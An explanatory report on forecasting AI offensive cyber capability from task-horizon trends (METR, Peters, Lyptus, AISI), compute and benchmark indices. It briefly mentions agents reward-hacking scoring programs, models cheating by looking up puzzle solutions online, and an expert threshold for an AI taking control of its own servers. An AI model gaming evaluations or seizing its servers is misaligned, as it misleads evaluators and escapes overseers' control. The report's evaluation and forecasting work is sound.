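# Forecasting AI cyber capability from general trends in task length and compute

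## What is a task horizon, and how is its growth measured?

AI agents can now search a program for security weaknesses and write code that exploits them. An *agent* is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, read the results and continue. The companies and governments that defend computer networks want to know how good these agents will be in a year or two. Forecasters often answer by extending a trend from outside cyber security, such as growth in the length of the software tasks that agents complete or in the amount of computation behind the models. Can these general trends show when AI will reach a given level of cyber ability?

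The best-known general trend in task length comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs to do them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced this measure because ordinary benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) quickly become too easy, and a score on one does not translate into a score on the next. Human working time is a scale most people have a feel for, and it can be used to compare models as far apart as GPT-2 (2019) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025).

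An AI agent's *task horizon*, which METR calls the time horizon, is the length of task at which the agent succeeds with a stated probability. Task length is the time a human expert needs to complete the task. The agent succeeds half the time on tasks at its *50% horizon* and four times in five on tasks at its *80% horizon*.

### Measuring one model

Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven were research-engineering problems in machine learning, rated at eight hours each. The team wrote the other 66, which take a person 30 seconds or less, so that it could also measure the weak models from before 2023. One of the shortest tasks, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick the shell script out of four file names. A 56-minute task is to work out from example files how one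 data format maps onto another and write a script that does the conversion. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster on a graphics processor. A computer scores every attempt, so each task needs a clear criterion of success.

A *human baseline* is the measured, rather than estimated, time that human experts took on a task. METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, with about five years of experience on average, and asked them to work as fast as they could with much the same instructions and tools as the agents. The 2025 paper uses more than 800 of these attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. For each task, METR took the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. For 21 tasks without baselines, METR used researchers'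 estimates.

Each agent attempts each task several times, about eight in the 2025 paper and six in METR's current procedure. Every run has a *token budget*, a cap on the amount of text (counted in word fragments called tokens) that the agent may read and write. The budget is a measure of the compute spent on the attempt, and an agent that exhausts it can fail a task that it would otherwise have solved. The procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore includes a check that the model had enough tokens. It also includes a check for reward hacks, runs in which the agent games the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR records each run as a success or a failure, and where a task has a graded score, it sets the pass mark at human performance.

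What remains is to turn more than a thousand successes and failures into one number. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near 1 on very short tasks to near 0 on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(β · log2(t / h)))

In this formula, p is the probability that the agent completes a task, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. The term log2(t / h) is the number of doublings from h to t, so going from ten minutes to twenty counts the same as going from one hour to two. Fitting the curve means finding the h and β that best match the recorded results. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and exp(0) is 1, so p is one half, which is why h is the 50% horizon. Each further doubling of task length divides the agent's odds of success by exp(β). Kwa and colleagues write the curve with a plain logarithm, and using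 base 2 instead changes only the unit of β.

A model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and β = 0.6 has a 35% chance of completing a two-hour task, since log2(t / h) is 1 and the success rate is 1 / (1 + exp(0.6)). On a four-hour task, its success rate is 23%. Its 80% horizon is the task length at which p = 0.8, which requires the exponential term to equal 0.25. Then 0.6 · log2(t / 60) equals ln(0.25), or −1.386, so t is 60 minutes halved 2.31 times, or about 12 minutes. The same model therefore has a horizon of one hour at 50% success and about 12 minutes at 80%, so a forecast that omits the success rate is ambiguous by a factor of five.

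The size of this gap depends only on β. On METR's tasks, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between roughly 0.54 and 0.69. Extending the example's curve to 99% reliability gives a horizon of 18 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result substantially.

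### From single models to a doubling time

To measure growth, METR plots the horizons of *frontier models*, those among the most capable at their release, against their release dates. It then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the *doubling time*. If the line is log2(h) = a + b · d, where h is the horizon and d is the release date in days, the horizon doubles every 1/b days.

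The doubling time can be roughly estimated from two models. Kwa and colleagues put the 50% horizon of GPT-2 at two seconds and that of o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, at 110 minutes. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or 11.7 doublings in a little over six years, at between six and seven months each. Their fit through all the frontier models gave a doubling time of 207 days, about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. On these tasks, then, the two horizons grow at about the same pace, with the 80% horizon about a fifth as long. A factor of five is 2.3 doublings, so at 207 days per doubling, agents reach a given task length at 80% reliability about 16 months after they reach it at 50%.

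The growth rate of task horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. If the one-hour tasks in the suite happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon will be overestimated but the slope will hardly change, which is why Kwa and colleagues trusted the trend more than any single estimate. An outside re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports them. It carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons changed more, rising by 28 to 47% once the calculation accounted for failed human attempts. The re-analysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the doubling time.

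In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, and recomputed the trend. The last column below converts the newer doubling times into yearly growth.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, January 2026 suite | Growth per year, January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
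| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The two figures in the top row agree partly because METR did not rerun the oldest models and reused their old estimates. In the lower rows, the change of tasks alone made a difference. On the new suite, the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57% while that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the trend line through largely the same models became steeper. METR suggests that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. A doubling time therefore depends on both the models and the tasks used to measure it, and may not hold for cyber tasks.

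Fits that start in later years show faster growth. This could be a real acceleration, and Kwa and colleagues had already found o3 significantly above the long-run trend line. It could also be partly due to the small number of models in a short window. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but no interval for the fit since 2024.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% time horizon any model would have that December. The best model's horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 by December. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent, faster growth rate was the true one. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours by early March, and called her forecast much too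 conservative. She did not take the 12 hours literally, because the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR corrected a statistical mistake in its fits that same month, and in May it marked all readings above 16 hours on the existing suite as unreliable. On 20 November 2026, it addressed the shortage of long tasks with a new round of measurements, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models did worse on work that called for judgment. For example, METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful.

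*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that task horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Both news accounts give a doubling time of four months for METR's original chart, but the 2025 paper gave seven. The 3.6-month figure is second-hand, but a rough check gives a similar result. Going from o3's 121 minutes on the January suite to a 40-hour week takes 4.3 doublings, and o3 and Astra were released roughly 17 months apart, so each doubling took a little under four months. About four months is a fair summary of the recent general trend, compared with seven for the whole period since 2019. Over two years, a seven-month doubling time multiplies a horizon by about 11, and a four-month doubling time multiplies it by 64.

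### What a horizon is not

A task horizon is measured by how long the tasks take people. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours does not necessarily run unattended for two hours, and METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The agent also does not have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. When METR rated GPT-5 at two hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

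An eight-hour horizon also does not mean that an AI system can do a professional's full day of work. METR's human testers start a task without knowing the project, like a new hire or a freelancer, while an employee already knows it. On a small set of METR's own code changes, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. Jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. And a thousand one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task, since many workers or copies of a model could split them up.

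Figures from an AI company show how much these differences can matter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers the work of the company's own researchers, reports that in October 2026 agents succeeded on an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Putting the October figures into METR's formula, with each group of tasks placed at its geometric midpoint, gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, both far shorter than a work week.

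In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam also estimates 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting upward for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes for Google. Two points are too few to fit a curve reliably, so the exact match is partly luck. Naam calculates that the 80% horizons people extrapolate from benchmark trends are 33 times longer than OpenAI's. He attributes part of that gap, perhaps a factor of ten, to insiders' familiarity with their own work, and much of the rest to the messiness of real work.

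His complaint extends to the rate of growth, and the same calculation partly supports it. The March figures imply a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, which means that this horizon doubled roughly every five months, close to METR's pace. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The two horizons had grown together on METR's test tasks but apparently did not on OpenAI's daily work, although the 80% values lie well outside the range of task lengths used in the calculation.

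### Cyber tests

METR's suite includes some cyber tasks among its software tasks. A *cyber horizon* is a task horizon measured only on finding and exploiting security weaknesses, and measuring one takes purpose-built tests, commonly of two kinds. A *capture-the-flag (CTF) task* is a self-contained security puzzle that the solver completes by recovering a hidden string, the flag. It suits METR's method well because a program can check the string and an evaluator can time a person on the puzzle. A *cyber range* is a simulated network in which an agent must chain many attack steps, such as breaking into one machine, finding a password there and using it to reach the next. Each step depends on the one before, as METR looks for in a long task, but a human baseline has to cover the whole chain.

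## How are general trends turned into forecasts of cyber capability?

A forecast of a cyber horizon needs a starting value and a growth rate. If the horizon is h0 today and doubles every D months, the time until it reaches a longer target h is

months = D · log2(h / h0)

Some forecasters measure both numbers on cyber tasks. Others take one or both from general trends, assuming that AI systems improve at hacking about as fast as they do at other work.

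### Borrowing the general growth rate

The simplest method is to measure the cyber horizon once and assume it will grow at the doubling time METR found for software tasks. The forecast will be wrong if cyber horizons grow faster or slower than software horizons. In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (July 2025), Sean Peters, a software engineer, applied METR's method to five sets of cyber tasks. He thought that the same things, such as larger models, better algorithms and more computation per answer, probably drive both trends, which is a reason to expect similar growth rates.

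Peters estimated that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes on cyber tasks, and that this horizon doubled about every five months. At that rate, he wrote, it could reach a full week in "a little over five years". By his figures, it would take less time. A 40-hour week is 400 times six minutes, or 8.6 doublings, which would take 43 months at his rate, until February 2029. At METR's doubling time of seven months, they would take about 60 months, until July 2030. Peters does not show his calculation, but his "little over five years" fits the seven-month rate. Even a 168-hour week would take only 10.7 doublings, or 54 months at the five-month rate.

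Peters described his five-month doubling time as almost matching METR's seven-month one. Over five years, however, a six-minute time horizon would grow to about 410 hours at Peters's rate and 38 hours at METR's, roughly an 11-fold difference.

In a follow-up, *extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) wrote that such plots are meant to give policymakers an understandable trend but cannot show how large the risk is. He asked what it would take for AI to carry out hour-long or day-long chains of attack steps. If the 50% horizon keeps doubling every five months from its mid-2025 level of six minutes, it will reach an hour after 17 months, in late 2026, and an eight-hour day after 32 months, in early 2028.

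### Assuming a fixed gap

A forecaster can also start from the general horizon and assume that cyber stays a certain distance behind it. Peters's six-minute cyber horizon was about a tenth of the 60 minutes that METR had reported for software tasks. This gap can be expressed as a ratio, with cyber horizons a tenth as long at any given date, or as a lag, the time cyber horizons will take to reach the current length of software horizons.

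The ratio and the lag are the same thing when both horizons grow at the same rate. Let the general horizon be G(t) = G0 · 2^(t/D), where t is the time in months and G0 is the horizon at the start. If the cyber horizon is R times shorter, it equals G(t) / R. Dividing by R undoes log2(R) doublings, and each doubling takes D months, so the cyber horizon today equals the general horizon of D · log2(R) months ago:

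lag = D · log2(R)

A tenfold gap in time horizon is 3.32 doublings, or a lag of about 23 months if horizons double every seven months and about 17 months if they double every five.

When growth speeds up, a forecaster has to choose whether to hold fixed the ratio between software and cyber horizons or the lag between them. At a doubling time of seven months, a tenfold ratio corresponds to a lag of about 23 months. Suppose the general doubling time then drops to four months and stays there for several years. If the ratio stays at ten, the lag shrinks to 13 months. If the lag stays at 23 months, cyber horizons end up 56 times shorter than software horizons, which is more than five times the gap under a fixed ratio. If cyber horizons grow faster than software horizons, neither the ratio nor the lag is constant. With doubling times of five months for cyber and seven for software, a tenfold gap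 closes in a little under five years.

Whether the gap is likely to last depends on its cause. Peters suggested that much of it could come from how he timed the tasks. His only real human times were those of the first team to solve a puzzle in an international competition, and such teams probably work much faster than the professionals METR hired. Using faster people's times makes the AI's measured horizon shorter, even if the AI is equally good at both kinds of work. This gap would probably persist as a constant ratio. Peters also thought that models might really be worse at hacking, because one wrong step can ruin an exploit and the agent gets little feedback on what went wrong. That gap could shrink if models get better at recovering from mistakes.

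### Fitting a trend to cyber data alone

A forecaster with cyber results for many models can skip the general trend and fit a line to the cyber horizons themselves. This assumes that the cyber trend will continue and that the tests measured it well. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, used METR's method to fit such a line. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the firm's doubling times as 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The table applies these rates and the earlier ones to Peters's starting point of six minutes in July 2025.

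| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Time to a 40-hour horizon | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Recent general trend | 35 months | May 2028 |
| 5 months | Peters, cyber tasks | 43 months | February 2029 |
| 5.7 months | Lyptus, cyber tasks since 2024 | 49 months | August 2029 |
| 7 months | METR, software tasks since 2019 | 60 months | July 2030 |
| 9.8 months | Lyptus, cyber tasks since 2019 | 85 months | July 2032 |

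The two Lyptus rates come from the same study but produce forecast dates almost three years apart. The starting value matters too. Lyptus estimated a horizon of roughly three hours for the best models of early 2026, using other tasks and time estimates from security professionals. Starting from three hours, a horizon that doubles every 5.7 months would reach 40 hours in about 21 months, in late 2027.

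The conversion between ratio and lag also works within cyber. Clark (*Import AI 452*, 2026) quotes Lyptus's estimate that GLM-5, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run), is 5.7 months behind the best closed models. On Lyptus's recent trend, the cyber horizon doubles every 5.7 months, so GLM-5's should be about half that of the best closed models.

Small samples are the main weakness of this method. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, checked its own cyber trend by refitting the line with one model left out at a time. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model was missing. Over two years, even that narrow range gives increases from 28-fold to 58-fold.

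### Predicting cyber scores from a general index

Instead of task length, a forecaster can extrapolate a model's overall score on many benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, combines benchmark results into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each benchmark, it also fits a curve that gives the score to expect at any value of the index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula:

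score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α · (C − b)))

Here C is the model's index value, b is the difficulty of the benchmark on the same scale, and α is the steepness of the curve. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. For example, on a cyber benchmark with invented values of b = 160 and α = 0.15, a model at 150 has an expected score of 18% and a model at 165 has an expected score of 68%. A forecaster extends the trend in the index to a future date and puts the resulting C into the formula. The method assumes that future models will have the same balance of cyber and general skill as the models used to fit the curve, which would be false for a model trained specially for hacking.

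The general ECI contains almost no cyber benchmarks, so Epoch built a separate Cyber ECI by adding 34 of them. Epoch warns against using it to compare long-run growth in cyber and general ability, because its method scales every domain's index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. Parallel trends in the two indices would therefore not be evidence of equal doubling times. The Cyber ECI can still show a sudden jump by one model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) fitted a straight line to an early version of the index from the start of 2025 onward and measured each model's distance from that line in months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

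*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), published in April 2025, combines a cyber-only trend with a general measure. It supplied the cyber numbers for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress accelerates sharply. Dean first fitted an S-shaped curve to the best models' scores on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks from professional-level competitions. In his forecast, the leading US company's best internal model would solve 40% of the tasks in December 2024, 80% a year later and all of them by December 2026.

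Dean then turned these scores into a "hacking horizon", a 50% horizon that measures task length by how long a top five-person team takes, rather than a single expert. The hardest Cybench task had taken the fastest team 25 hours. Dean assumed that solving every puzzle up to a given length corresponds to solving about half of all hacking tasks of that length, since puzzles are better specified. He then divided by five, because competition puzzles are known to have a solution, while a team attacking a real system might have to try about five approaches before one works. A perfect Cybench score thus gave a hacking horizon of five hours. This again uses a fixed ratio between competition puzzles and hacking in general.

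Cybench cannot measure ability beyond a perfect score, so Dean used his forecast of how much AI would speed up AI research to guide his 2027 forecast. He assumed that this speedup would be highly correlated with hacking ability.

| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of AI research | 1.05× | 1.3× | 2× | 5× | 25× | 1,000× |
| Hacking horizon | 10 min | 50 min | 5 h | 24 h | 400 h | 200,000 h |

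In Dean's forecast, the hacking horizon doubles about every five months up to December 2026, much like the cyber horizons Peters measured, and about every two weeks in the last four months of 2027. No measurements on cyber tasks support this acceleration. In each step of 2027, the horizon grows by roughly the 1.7th power of the growth in research speed, so an error in the forecast of research speed becomes a larger error in the forecast of hacking.

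### Predicting from compute

Models also improve because companies use more computation to train them, and a forecaster can extrapolate this training compute instead of the horizon. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modeled METR's horizon as the result of training compute and better algorithms. They assumed that spending on compute also produces the better algorithms, since researchers need compute to run experiments. Horizons and compute had both grown at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and from this they derived that the two growth rates must be proportional.

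If Whitfill and colleagues are right, horizons take twice as long to double when compute grows half as fast. Peters's week-long cyber horizon, five years away if horizons double every seven months, would be ten years away at half the compute growth. Using OpenAI's projection of its compute, Whitfill and colleagues found that models would reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. They had only limited experimental evidence for the theory, and it concerns software tasks, so a cyber forecast still needs a growth rate or gap from one of the other methods.

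Dean disagrees with Whitfill and colleagues about what happens if compute growth slows. Whitfill and colleagues' model rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their successors' algorithms fast enough to keep progress accelerating without more compute. Dean's figures for late 2027 depend on AI speeding up AI research enormously. Readers who doubt that this will happen have reason to discard most of the last year of Dean's forecast. If it does happen, compute trends will give little guidance.

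*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, recommends comparing several independent trend lines and trusting them more when they agree. The trends used for cyber are only partly independent, because software horizons, cyber horizons and index scores come from largely the same AI models. If Peters is right about the common causes, one slowdown would affect all of them. Agreement between these trends is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between fully independent ones.

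### Carrying the uncertainty forward

A forecast can give a range of dates to reflect uncertainty in the fitted trend line. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, a study of whether companies will use AI agents to build software they now buy, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) did this by fitting METR's trend line once to models since 2019 and once to models since 2023. The second fit gave a doubling time of 129 days. They then extended each line until it reached task lengths of a workday (8 hours), a workweek (40), a workmonth (167) and a workyear (2,000).

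Malo and colleagues used resampling to estimate a range. A computer drew models at random from the original list, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, then fitted a new line and recorded when it reached each task length. They repeated this 10,000 times and reported the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results. The range is wide when the line depends heavily on one or two models, because the line then changes a lot from draw to draw.

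If the trend since 2023 continues, the 50% horizon would reach a workweek around December 2026 and a workmonth around September 2027 (range April 2027 to February 2028). On the trend since 2019, it would reach a workweek in November 2027 and a workmonth in November 2028. The 80% horizon would reach a workyear between January 2030 and August 2032, depending on the trend.

These ranges leave out several sources of uncertainty. The two trends reach a one-workmonth horizon 14 months apart, while the range around the faster one is only ten months wide, so the choice of starting year matters more than the uncertainty that resampling captures. Malo and colleagues note that their ranges do not cover uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks. They also exclude models with horizons above 16 hours, and their data end with models released in April 2026. Each AI model's horizon is itself an estimate that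 depends on a statistical model, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) refits METR's data with alternative statistical models.

Resampling also does not test the shape of the curve. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits METR's horizons with an S-shaped curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling. Far below the ceiling, this curve is almost identical to an exponential, so past data cannot easily distinguish the two. But if the ceiling is below a workyear, only the exponential ever reaches a workyear.

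Malo and colleagues tested their method on past data by fitting a line only to frontier models released in 2023 and 2024. All eight later frontier models had longer horizons than the line predicted, by a median factor of 3.6. Resampling the early models could not have revealed a later speed-up.

A cyber forecast also carries the uncertainty of the gap between software and cyber capability. With a tenfold ratio and the 129-day doubling time, the lag is 14 months, which moves the forecast date for workweek-long tasks from December 2026 to about February 2028. That is a year earlier than Peters's five-month rate gives from his starting point. Malo and colleagues' 95% interval for the doubling time, 102 to 154 days, gives a lag of 11 to 17 months. Slower growth delays the software date and lengthens the lag, so a forecaster should compute both from each resampled trend line instead of combining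 two separate ranges.

### Forecasts by expert judgment

Government agencies usually forecast cyber threats without fitting a trend. For *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) combined classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic research and public sources. It used standard terms such as "unlikely" and "highly likely", each of which stands for a range of probabilities. The NCSC judged it almost certain that AI would keep making parts of cyber intrusion more effective, and unlikely that anyone would develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027. It thought skilled people would need to stay involved.

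The NCSC considered factors that a task horizon does not measure. It expected only states with money, good training data and expertise to get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations in the near term, while most other groups would adapt commercial and open-source models. It also considered defenders, noting that the time between the disclosure of a weakness and its exploitation had already shrunk to days. But the outlook gives no growth rate, so a reader cannot extend it to 2029 or work out how much a surprisingly strong new model should change it. A trend line allows both, and Epoch's estimate that a model is seven months ahead is an example of the second.

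Koch (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, also makes forecasts without fitting a trend. He reviews government assessments, industry reports and research on AI agents, and predicts what attackers will gain within 6, 18 and 36 months. In the last period, for example, he expects criminals to sell ready-made services that let more attackers run multi-step campaigns. Koch relies partly on the NCSC's outlook, so the two forecasts are not independent.

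Other forecasters combine test results with expert opinion. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) used human experts and language models simulating experts to estimate how scores on two cyber benchmarks translate into factors such as the success rate of attacks. The study then combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from each estimate to get a distribution of outcomes. Dean used experts to decide what level of ability would be dangerous. At a workshop in January 2025, he asked ten participants what hacking horizon an AI would need to take control of the servers it runs on. Their answers averaged roughly a year of work, which Dean counted as 3,000 hours, and his trend reached that level around October 2027. The date depends on ten people's guesses about the threshold and on the part of his forecast that no cyber test supports.

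## How fast have cyber task horizons grown when measured directly?

Three groups have tested enough models on cyber tasks to estimate a growth rate. Peters did so in July 2025 as a self-funded hobby project. Lyptus Research published a larger study in spring 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gives two estimates for the institute's own tasks, one made in November 2025 and one in February 2026.

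| | Peters | Lyptus Research | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 552, from five benchmarks | Seven benchmarks | Its own suite of self-contained tasks |
| Human times | Mostly estimates, made with AI help | Estimates from work with ten security professionals | Over a third measured, the rest expert estimates |
| Limit per attempt | 15 or 25 tool calls on the puzzles | 2 million tokens | 2.5 million tokens |
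| Success rate | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Horizon | 6 minutes (best models of mid-2025) | 3.2 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | 16 minutes (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Doubling time | About 5 months since 2019 | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 | 8 months (November estimate), 4.7 (February estimate) |

The doubling times range from 4.7 to 9.8 months. Over two years, a horizon grows 34-fold at the fastest rate and about 5.5-fold at the slowest. Much of that spread comes from how the three groups timed the tasks and which models they included.

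### The tasks and their human times

METR estimated GPT-2's software horizon at two seconds, so a suite that covers models back to 2019 needs tasks about that short. Two-thirds of Peters's 552 tasks are command-line exercises that take a person four minutes at most. He wrote 200 of these, which he named CyBashBench. In each, the model turns a plain-English request into a full command, finishes a half-written command, fills in a missing option or picks the right command from four. People's speed on tasks this short depends mainly on practice, so Peters used only commands that security professionals would type often. The other 162 exercises come from NL2Bash, an existing collection of English requests and matching shell commands, and are less specific to security.

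The remaining 190 tasks are CTF puzzles. Of these, 100 come from InterCode-CTF, which draws on a contest for high-school students, and 50 from NYU CTF Bench, which draws on a university competition. The other 40 make up Cybench, the professional-level set on which Dean based his forecast. In one of the beginners' puzzles, a server encrypts every message with the same key stream, so the solver can send it a known text and use the reply to recover the flag. One Cybench puzzle, which took the first successful team about 7.5 hours, involves a program that stores its list of registered keys in compressed form. The solver has to work out the compression method, then register a key crafted so that the program also accepts a second, unregistered key and grants administrator access.

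Only the 40 Cybench puzzles, 7% of the tasks, had real human times. For the two easier CTF sets, Peters and a language model estimated times by comparison with Cybench puzzles, so any bias in the Cybench times affects all three CTF sets. For NL2Bash, Peters estimated some tasks by hand, gave them to Claude Opus 4 as examples, reviewed its estimates for another batch and repeated the process. Peters, who is a software engineer, wrote that he relied more on AI as the tasks grew longer and more complex.

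Late in 2025, Peters and Jack Payne announced an extension to fix the study's main weaknesses. They planned to pay a security expert for time estimates, run each model three to five times per task instead of once, and add real software flaws, because all the longer tasks in the first study were puzzles. Lyptus's study closely matches this plan. It uses the same five benchmarks and adds CVE-Bench, in which the agent attacks real web applications with publicly known flaws, and CyberGym, in which it writes an input that triggers a known memory error in real software. Clark reports that Lyptus also built a data set of 291 tasks with transcripts of their completion, and that ten offensive-security professionals calibrated its time estimates.

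The new human times differ greatly from the old ones. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned web summary of the Lyptus study, lists the range of human times for each benchmark. It is a weak source, but its ranges can be compared with those from 2025.

| Benchmark | Peters, 2025 | Lyptus, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 1 to 30 seconds | 5 seconds to 5.6 minutes |
| NL2Bash | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | 9.5 seconds to 18 minutes |
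| InterCode-CTF | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | 4.5 to 41 minutes |
| NYU CTF Bench | 2 minutes to 6 hours | 35 minutes to 6.8 hours |
| Cybench | 2 minutes to 25 hours | 37 minutes to 6.3 hours |
| CVE-Bench | not used | 2.4 to 4.6 hours |
| CyberGym | not used | 2.8 to 6.5 hours |

Lyptus may have picked different tasks from some of these benchmarks, which would account for part of the difference. Even so, the estimate for the easiest InterCode puzzle rose from ten seconds to four and a half minutes, while the longest time on Cybench fell to a quarter of its old value. First-solve times can understate the work on an easy puzzle, but they can also overstate it on a hard one, because a competing team may work on several puzzles before it submits a flag. The new estimates are longer for short tasks and shorter for long ones, which affects both the horizons and their growth.

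AISI's suite covers skills such as web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI calls the tasks narrow to distinguish them from its cyber ranges. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks, a far larger share than in Peters's study, and used expert estimates for the rest. Six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12.

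### How the agents ran

Peters gave each model one attempt per task. On the CTF puzzles, the agent worked in an isolated container and failed if it had not found the flag after 15 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) on InterCode or 25 on the harder sets. A puzzle that had taken a world-class team hours therefore had to be solved within 25 actions. For the command-line exercises, another model, o4-mini, judged whether an answer did the same thing as the reference command. GPT-2 and GPT-3 can only continue a text, so Peters gave them the exercises in templates with worked examples and assigned them a zero on every CTF puzzle without running it.

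Several times he also caught a model cheating by searching the web for published solutions, and he then restricted its network access. He thought it nearly certain that the training data of many models contained some of the puzzles. This could affect the growth rate as well as the scores, because the 2025 models could have trained on puzzles from competitions that took place after GPT-2 was trained.

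Peters fitted his trend line to seven of the nine models: GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. He left out o4-mini, which he had not classed as state of the art, although it had the longest horizon by a narrow margin. He attributed its lead to chance. With one attempt per task and few tasks longer than ten minutes, a handful of lucky solves can change the models' ranking.

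Lyptus limited its agents to two million tokens instead of limiting their actions. This still holds the models back. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus reran the model's failed tasks with ten million tokens. Lyptus tested 15 models, from GPT-2 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, 12 of which came out in 2024 or later.

AISI caps each task at 2.5 million tokens and runs every model in the same kind of simple agent program. It accepts that this setup understates what the newest models can do, because keeping it fixed makes results comparable over time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the cap also changes how fast frontier capability appears to grow.

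### How long the horizons are

In Peters's measurements, the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes in mid-2025. About eight months later, according to figures quoted by Clark, Lyptus measured 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Growth alone cannot explain this jump. At the growth rate Peters found, the horizon would have reached only about 18 minutes, a tenth of what Lyptus measured. To reach 3.2 hours, it would have had to double every seven weeks.

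Most of the gap must therefore come from differences in method. Lyptus counted many of the easier puzzles as much longer tasks, so a model that solves them gets a longer horizon. Its agents also had more room to work than a 25-action limit allows. Lyptus's horizon level is more believable because security professionals helped set the task times.

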